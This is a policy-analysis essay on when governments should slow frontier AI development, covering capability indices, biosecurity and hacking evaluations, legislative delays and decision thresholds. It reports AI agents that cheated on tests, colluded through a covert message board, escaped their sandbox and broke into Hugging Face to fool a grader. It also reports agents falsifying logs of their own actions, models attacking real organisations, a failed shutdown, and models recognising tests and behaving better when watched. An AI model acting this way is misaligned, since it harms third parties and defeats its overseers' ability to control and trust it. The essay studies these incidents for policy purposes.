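The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. As evidence, he cites four recent models that went through the later training stages together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour on an automated audit, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

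That is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour, and the comparison doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, the subject of his argument. Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining makes better monitors too. Neither company has published evidence that settles which effect is larger.

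Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project accept most of these criticisms. They add the risk of an overhang, because better training methods would accumulate unused while the limit was in force, and a rival could steal those methods. They also think existing base models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a loss limit alone would not prevent the outcome it is meant to delay. They still support the proposal if a reasonable third party acts as referee, because no standard exists now and a flawed one can be amended.

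This seems about right, and the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. The o3 example is enough to rule out a limit based on training loss alone, but Pachocki didn't propose one. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add scores from finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and the extent of AI-led research.

### What the capability index measures

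Scores from finished models do include the gains from reinforcement learning, but a test becomes less useful for comparing models once they answer most of its questions correctly. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that skilled non-experts mostly get wrong, even with half an hour and internet access. GPT-4 scored 39% on it in 2023, below the 65% scored by people with doctorates in the relevant field. Two years later, the best models scored above 90% on its hardest subset, which left little room to measure further improvement.

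The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many tests. It assumes that each model has a single ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a slope α that describes how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI's index estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope by finding the values that best fit all the results together. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 150 scores 50%, one at 170 scores 88%, and one at 190 scores 98%. The first 20-point gain in capability raises the test score by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10, so the index needs harder tests as models improve.

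By Epoch AI's figures, the record was 154 in November 2025, with a plausible range of about 152 to 158, and 174 a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared different curves on four measures of ability, including the index, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The size of the acceleration depends partly on the scale, though, because, as with IQ points, a step from 120 to 130 may not represent the same gain in ability as one from 160 to 170.

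The index is harder to game than loss. A company that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor has a decent chance of catching a lie. Outsiders can also run the tests on any released model. But scores depend on how the tests are set up. Fable 5.2 scores 174 on Epoch AI's version and 179.4 on Anthropic's, where the company tests its own models in their best configuration. That five-point difference is about three months of progress at the past year's pace, enough to determine whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

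The bigger limitation is that the best models are unreleased. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version, almost seven points above Fable 5.2. At 20 points a year, that is four months of progress. A government that relied on public scores would be that far behind the models it most needed to know about, which is a strong argument for putting evaluators inside the companies.

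### From a test score to a risk

A general index can't show whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company. Companies and government institutes test for such abilities separately.

Written tests are the easiest way to assess a model's knowledge of biology, but a high score does not show that the model can help a beginner complete laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists answered 22% correctly on questions chosen to match their specialities, and o3 answered 44%. A randomised trial that summer gave 153 novices several weeks of laboratory tasks, with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Access to AI made no measurable difference to how many completed the core sequence of tasks, which about 5%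 of the AI group did, against 7% of the others. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025.

Suppose a plan has five steps. A novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four, which depend on knowledge, but only a 2% chance of completing the fifth, which requires hands-on skill. The plan succeeds 1.3% of the time. An AI that made the first four steps certain would score perfectly on a test of knowledge but raise the plan's chance of success only to 2%. If a later model's coaching raised the novice's chance at the fifth step to 50%, the plan would succeed about a third of the time or more, while the knowledge score might not change.

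Hacking tests come closer to the real activity because a model can carry out the attack itself. Britain's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. With a fixed token budget, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in 2024, and the best model of February 2026 completed 9.8. Giving models ten times the budget improved results by up to 59%, so scores depend on the budget as well as the model, and a tester with little money will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. Unlike a well-run company, the simulated network had no defenders to notice the intrusion and respond.

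Even a perfectly realistic test measures only one part of the risk. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. If a model raises that chance from 1% to 2% and five people a year try, it adds one successful attack every 20 years. If anyone can download the model and 500 people a year try, it adds five a year. The test score is the same in both cases. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well the targets defend themselves, and a government can change all of these without slowing AI development.

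A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. If a model fails an easy test despite experts' best efforts to make it succeed, it probably can't do a harder task, unless it is recognising the test and holding back. As models pass more of the tests, evaluators can no longer rule out danger this way, often well before anyone can prove it exists. Anthropic reached that point in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did.

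Biology and hacking tests also measure what a model could do for a person with bad intentions. A high score doesn't show whether the model would do anything similar on its own, as when the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face with no criminal directing them.

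## Signposts from incidents and failed safety tests

Capability tests measure what a model could do, incidents show what models have done without being asked, and research on alignment and oversight shows whether developers can prevent further incidents or catch them in time. A government needs all three kinds of evidence, because a very capable model may be safe if people can control it, and constant misbehavior by a weak model can do little damage. A single incident can prove that a kind of failure is possible, but it is much weaker evidence of how often to expect that failure.

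### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In early July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses with customers so that it could measure the agents' full ability. Most of the agents that caused trouble were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

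Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they turned a shared software store into a message board and found a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) calculated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The agents divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

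Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. But they had read that the grader would also check how they got them, so they looked for ways to fool the grader. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. The next day agents used these and previously unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face and look for clues about the grader. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents got their answers, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the ones they already had.

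The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who said the computing power for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

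Luck may have limited the damage, because many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators think an unexpected outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed a break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI began investigating only on 19 July, when an alert led it to agents that had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It connected this to the Hugging Face break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July.

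There had been earlier signs. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, engineers rebuilt the software store, which wiped the message board. The leaders handling the outage didn't know what the board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board a day later. OpenAI had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though it improved that version using lessons from the attack.

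### What investigators found and what they left open

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A few refused to join. During the main attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board took part. No agent alerted a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

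Some agents also altered parts of the records of their own actions to fool the automated grader. The investigators found little sign of agents trying to hide from people. This is the most reassuring result, because agents plotting against their developers would have had to hide from them. But it is uncertain, because the three investigators had far too much text to read themselves and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

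How far the attack reflects these models' general behaviour remains disputed. OpenAI's technical report describes an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, unusual persistence and messages from other agents. When OpenAI reran the test with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI also found that complex cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had been increasing during training, which had sometimes rewarded them. The test therefore brought out tendencies the model already had. OpenAI's public summary calls the incident a "warning shot".

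The outside investigators had agreed not to examine whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A government deciding whether to slow development would most want answers to these questions.

### Other incidents, and two pauses

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports finding six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest dated from April. The models had not needed to escape, because someone had mistakenly left the internet connected, although their instructions said they had no internet access.

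The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising the target was real. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. A newer, unreleased model stopped without being told to when it realised its target was real.

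At first Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Then Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's tests, where the model had internet access by design. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, named two alignment failures, motivated reasoning and recklessness. The Hugging Face attack was unusual mainly for its scale. Meta has also disclosed an incident of this type, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. METR has documented dozens more across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

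OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. When the company announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), arguing that pacing means taking enough time to meet a safety standard and doesn't require a fixed delay.

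The new safeguards failed about a month later, on 20 September, when another research model got onto the internet from a restricted training environment. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown didn't work and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training again (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026) and resumed on 1 October. Both pauses were voluntary, and the second escape showed that a company can misjudge when it is safe to restart.

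### Amodei's six to twelve months

In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents no more misaligned than those in the July attack, but much more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would put the danger between March and September 2027.

For this to happen, capabilities must keep rising, misalignment must stay about as bad, and someone must again run many agents with little supervision. Capabilities are very likely to keep rising. Between February and April 2026, the best single attempt on the AI Security Institute's simulated network improved from 22 of 32 steps to all 32. The damage figure isn't absurd, since NotPetya, a program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage without being able to look for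 new security flaws as it spread. Still, holding the entire internet against defenders who also have AI is far harder than breaking into one company. Amodei also gives no calculation for his dates.

Misalignment may become less severe. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested did anything as bad. If cheating during training causes much of the problem, developers can reduce it by repairing the environments, without first solving alignment in general. But these repairs take constant work. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its environments for about a month to check them, and flagged more than 10% as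 faulty.

Lack of supervision should be the easiest condition to change, but events in September showed that a company can try to change it and fail. OpenAI expects other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon, and nobody can make everyone who uses those models run monitors.

If the chances of the three conditions are 90%, 40% and 30%, each given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is about 11%. These numbers are illustrative, but with odds like these, Amodei's worry can be reasonable even if the disaster he describes is unlikely to happen on his schedule. His argument is strongest as a case for better containment and monitoring, which would reduce the risk without delaying anything else. It becomes a case for slowing development if companies can't improve containment and monitoring as fast as their models. People could also probably recover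 from a botnet disaster, so the forecast has little direct bearing on extinction.

### Why a quiet period proves little

Several months without another incident are only weak evidence that the danger has receded, though officials may conclude that it has. Suppose they think developers' control methods are equally likely to be good or bad. They expect a serious incident in 10% of quarters if the methods are good and 40% if they are bad. An incident would raise the chance that the methods are bad from 50% to 80%. A quarter with no known incident would lower it only to 40%, or to 46% if half of all incidents never become public.

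Many incidents could go unnoticed. Anthropic took about three months to find its earliest case, and the two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. A company that knows about an incident may not disclose it, although some state laws now require reports. Ball told Axios in September that OpenAI had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents and that it wasn't the only company without one.

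Dangerous behaviour can also be too rare for tests to find. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and a test of 1,000 runs would miss something that rare 96% of the time. Some behaviour appears only when models work for a long time on open-ended problems. OpenAI described a long-running model whose unwanted behaviour was discovered during limited internal use, after its existing tests had missed it.

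Models may also recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this recognition was becoming more common.

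Training can encourage this habit. In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, partly because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, and Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will look safer than it is. A model may also do real harm if it mistakes the world for a test.

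The July agents left an enormous amount of evidence because they weren't trying to hide from people. A misaligned model that understood its position better would have a reason to behave well until nobody could stop it. Incidents are therefore mostly evidence of careless misalignment. Concealed misalignment is more dangerous because it might produce no small failures before the first large one, which could be irreversible.

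### Whether small disasters make governments act

The July attack affected people in the industry. More than 1,100 employees signed the letter on pacing within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, and Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown. It had much less effect on federal policy. The FRONTIER Act appeared two days after the disclosure, too soon for the attack to have been its main cause. In September Bessent rejected a pause. The White House accord came nine days after OpenAI's second escape and left the companies to police themselves, and in November Amodei was still asking Congress for a law.

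Small disasters have sometimes changed the law quickly. In autumn 1937 more than 100 Americans, many of them children, died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety. Reformers had been trying to pass a stronger drug law since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed one requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The deaths had an obvious cause and identifiable victims, and the reformers already had a bill. The Hugging Face attack injured no one, and its cause is complicated to explain.

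A near miss can make people less careful. Engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how each safe return made this damage seem more acceptable, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. The same thing seems to have happened on a small scale in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. Anthropic found that its reviewers had likewise dismissed some correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms.

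So a government can't count on a small disaster to make it act in time. If one does change opinion, the government can use the opportunity much better if it already has a bill drafted and inspectors trained.

### What would justify easing limits

The same evidence can help a government decide when to relax a slowdown. In September 2026, neither of the two leading companies seemed close to the point where that would be justified. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

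A company's own statement that it feels ready is poor evidence, since OpenAI had restarted some training before the September escape. In August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before its largest run, but gave no level that would be enough. A government could ask for specific results:

| Protection | What would count | Where things stood in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Monitors catch nearly all misbehaviour that outside evaluators plant without warning | OpenAI's monitors caught the July behaviour, but only in retrospect |
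| Containment | The strongest models try for months to escape and fail | OpenAI's models were still finding ways out in October |
| Shutdown | Surprise drills stop every copy in time | It failed in September, and OpenAI then rebuilt it |
| Alignment | Models stop and tell a person when a task is impossible, in real use as well as in tests | One unreleased Claude model stopped by itself |

The October result comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes models breaking out of hardened test machines, finding new routes to the internet and communicating between tasks that should have been separate. It is better for the company to find these weaknesses first, but a government should want such searches to find nothing before it relaxes a limit. By November OpenAI was training without a live internet connection and could stop a model's output within 35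 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Monitoring is the easiest of these to measure. If monitors caught all of 300 planted attempts, evaluators could be 95% confident that the monitors would miss fewer than 1% of similar attempts. Evaluators would learn much less about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to plant. Alignment is harder to measure because a model may recognise the test, so evaluators would have to compare how it behaves in tests and in ordinary use, and look inside the model for signs that it recognises tests. Pachocki's proposed milestone, a successor to reading a model's written reasoning, would also count.

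The standard also has to get stricter as models improve. In July the agents took just under 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server to administrator access across several clusters. OpenAI's August rules aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and gave staff another 30 to decide whether to stop the activity, which would have been fast enough in July. Agents working ten times as fast would need less than 80 minutes, leaving staff about 20 minutes to spare. At twenty times the speed, they would finish within the hour allowed for the alert and the decision.

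## How long governments take to act

Governments take months or years to respond to danger, while a company's security staff can respond in minutes. Someone first has to detect a change in what AI can do and confirm that it isn't a measurement error. Officials then have to decide how to respond, find or create the legal authority, and make companies comply. If the response depends on a treaty, each country also needs a way to verify what the others are doing. AI keeps improving during these steps, so the trigger has to come early enough for governments to complete them before the danger arrives.

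### How early a trigger has to fire

Suppose an indicator of danger doubles every d months and the response takes L months. To finish in time, a government has to set the trigger no higher than

trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−L/d)

If the indicator doubles every four months and the government takes 12 months to respond, the indicator will double three times before the response takes effect. The trigger must therefore be set at one eighth of the dangerous level. If it were set at half, the indicator would reach four times the dangerous level by the time the government had finished responding.

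A government that can respond in two months can set its trigger at 71% of the dangerous level. Evidence is usually better that close to the danger, so a false alarm is less likely. Misjudging the speed of progress also does less harm. If the indicator doubles every two months instead of the expected four, the slow government finishes responding when it is at eight times the dangerous level, and the fast one when it is at 1.4 times.

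A two-month response requires powers granted in advance, but these may not be enough. A 12-month response might take one month to detect the change, two to confirm it, one to decide, six to pass a law and two to enforce it. Passing the law beforehand cuts the response to six months and moves the trigger from 13% of the dangerous level to 35%. Getting down to two months also requires inspectors who have practised enforcing a limit and evaluators who are already inside the companies, since METR's work at Anthropic alone took longer than two months.

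A treaty takes even longer. America and Russia announced talks on the New START nuclear treaty in April 2009, and inspections under it began two years later, in April 2011, even though both countries had decades of experience inspecting each other's weapons. With a doubling every four months, the trigger would have to be set at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level to allow for a two-year delay.

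### Three laws and what they allow

The main laws on frontier AI took between one and more than five years to go from a proposal to powers that officials could use:

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | In force | Months from proposal to force | Can the government slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024; enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 | 39, or 63 for those powers | Only indirectly, by restricting sales in Europe |
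| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | No, it can mainly see |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | No, it can mainly see |

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Legislators added them during negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Commission can now evaluate these models, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop an American company from training a model or using it to build the next one.

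California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which could help officials detect a problem before a release. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking the law, including for failing to follow its own framework, so it could penalise a company that promised to pause at some level of capability and then didn't. However, a million dollars is very little to a company that spends billions on training. New York's law is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

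Legislators in both states had tried to go further. SB 1047, which a California senator introduced in February 2024, would have forbidden companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also banned such releases, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. SB 53's 12 months are therefore a poor guide to how long a law allowing a slowdown would take. California took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to get a law that mostly requires disclosure.

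Governments had a reason to begin with disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the most important risks. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, and worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

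These delays are long compared with the time left under current forecasts. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, AI research is almost completely automated by the end of 2027. If that is right, a government that needs 12 months must start by the end of 2026. One that needs 22 months, as New York did, should have started at the end of February 2026. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research then, and few people would have accepted that figure as a reason for restrictions.

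Legislatures can move much faster in a crisis. In 2008 Congress passed a $700 billion rescue of the banks within two weeks of the Treasury's request. By then large banks had failed and markets were falling, so legislators could see what would happen if they did nothing. A government can't count on such an obvious crisis before it loses control of an AI system.

### Export controls on released models

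In June 2026 a US government order led to two frontier models going offline within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department letter arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, telling the company to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably determine its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, and by midnight they were unavailable worldwide, according to the R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said it would restore access the next day (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*).

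The government could act this quickly because it used an existing law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

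The order's legal basis was doubtful. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners. It also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Inside the United States, the government can treat giving technology to a foreigner as an export only if someone releases the technology itself. A person using Fable sees its answers but not its code or weights. The department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order partly on these grounds.

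Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order had at least a plausible legal basis but that the facts were unclear. The government said that a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and turn it into something like a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases.

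The few hours between the letter and the shutdown also exclude the time the partner took to find the problem and the time the government took to negotiate with Anthropic. The order left Anthropic free to train the models' successors. It could have disrupted some of the company's research because it covered foreign employees, but Rozenshtein pointed out that those employees might include the people needed to fix the safeguards. Export law would be a poor tool for stopping American researchers from training a model on American chips.

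### Where federal policy stands

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), dated 2 June, relies on companies' cooperation. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order's terms, this part doesn't authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

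An earlier draft reportedly included a voluntary 90-day review. The law firm King & Spalding, citing Politico, says the administration withdrew it in May after Sacks urged the president to reconsider. Trump cancelled the signing event and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead, according to PBS. Thirty days may be enough to find some dangerous hacking abilities, but the framework covers only models that developers volunteer, and the review begins when a company is preparing a release. By then the company may have been using the model in its own research for months.

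The September accord, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is also voluntary. It commits the companies to audits, internal controls and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Audits could help the government detect and confirm a problem sooner if the companies share the results, but the accord gives the government no new power to act on those results.

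The incident hotline with China, which the White House announced in September when Trump hosted a state visit, could also speed up detection. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model, Washington might learn of it in hours instead of weeks. But each country chooses whether to report an incident, and neither government has agreed to slow AI development after a call.

Congress is considering several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over the internet. It would have given the June letter a stronger legal basis, but it wouldn't cover training. A bipartisan draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If it overrode the California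 and New York laws before an equivalent federal system was working, officials would have less information than they do now.

None of these proposals would give the government a general power to slow training. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that even a power to block releases went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By November, Amodei was asking for further powers, including some over training. The United States therefore has a fast but legally doubtful way to withdraw a released model, and no comparable way to slow development before release.

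### Powers granted before they are needed

If a new law takes one to five years and an indicator doubles every few months, a government that waits for a signpost before it seeks legal powers will almost certainly act too late. A government can instead pass a law now that allows a slowdown only under stated conditions. Passing it doesn't require agreement that those conditions are close. Like the measures that keep chips trackable, the law preserves the option to act later, though the government may never use it.

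Regulators can be slow to use powers they already have. Amodei wants AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which already had the authority to ground aircraft when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. That December, the agency's analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and the agency grounded the plane three days later, after China and the European Union had done so. The order took effect almost immediately, but the agency took more than four months after the first crash to issue it. An agency overseeing AI would face similar pressure from companies whose products it wanted to stop.

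The opposite danger is that officials use the power for other purposes. In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 emergency powers law to impose tariffs on goods from most of the world. In February 2026, about a year after the first tariffs, the Supreme Court ruled that the law didn't allow them. If an unlawful order cut a company off from its best model for a year, the company might never recover its position.

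The June letter raised the same concern. The Pentagon had already tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a move Rozenshtein calls legally dubious, and the defence secretary celebrated the new restriction. The government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. These facts don't prove that officials wanted to punish the company, but without a published standard, nobody could check whether they had treated it like its rivals.

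Misusing the power to slow development would be more dangerous in AI than in most industries. Amodei warns that powerful AI could let someone seize power suddenly while avoiding the usual democratic checks. A president who could stop every company from using its strongest models, but kept access for the government, would be well placed to do that. Any law that allows a slowdown should therefore also apply to the government's own use of frontier models.

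This is a strong objection to a vague or permanent power, but a much weaker reason to pass no law. Officials already have broad powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and will probably stretch them in an emergency. A law written in advance can limit the grounds for an order and require officials to publish their evidence, and Congress is less likely to include such limits if it writes the law during a panic. For this reason, Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process. Anthropic supported a power to block unsafe releases even while objecting to how the government had treated Fable.

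Safeguards also take time. If an agency had to wait for an outside assessment that took as long as METR's before acting, it would lose most of the speed it gained from having the power. Courts handle a similar problem with temporary restraining orders. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. An AI regulator could have the power to halt a training run for 30 days on limited evidence, and need a court's approval to extend the halt.

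By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a mistaken 30-day halt of all American frontier development would shorten the country's lead over China by 10 to 20 days. That loss is tolerable if such errors are occasional. The losses would add up if an agency could issue one 30-day order after another, so the law would have to prevent it from using the same evidence to justify more than one order.

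## Rules that turn a signpost into a decision

A government that has the power to slow AI development still has to decide how much evidence is enough to use it. It can make two mistakes: slowing development when there was no danger, or failing to slow it when there was. Let C be the cost of a needless slowdown, L the cost of a missed one, and p the probability that the danger is real. On average, slowing down wastes (1 − p)·C and carrying on loses p·L, so the government does better to slow down when

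p > C/(C + L)

If a missed slowdown is 20 times as bad as a needless one, slowing down is the better choice once the probability that a slowdown is needed exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. At a probability of 6%, a slowdown would therefore still be the better choice, even though it would prove needless 94 times in 100.

A signpost changes p. Suppose officials start with p at 5%, and a signpost appears in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 10% of cases where it isn't. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 are dangerous, and the signpost appears in 40 of them. It also appears in 95 of the 950 harmless cases. The danger is real in 40 of the 135 cases with the signpost, or about 30%, and in 10 of the 865 cases without it, or about 1.2%.

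Someone who puts L at 20 times C should already be slowing down at 5%, so they mainly learn from this signpost that they don't need to slow down if it doesn't appear. Someone who puts L at only twice C has a threshold of 33% and wouldn't slow down even if the signpost appeared. The signpost changes the decision only for people who think a missed slowdown is between about 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a needless one. Better measurements won't bring people outside that range into agreement.

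### What the two costs depend on

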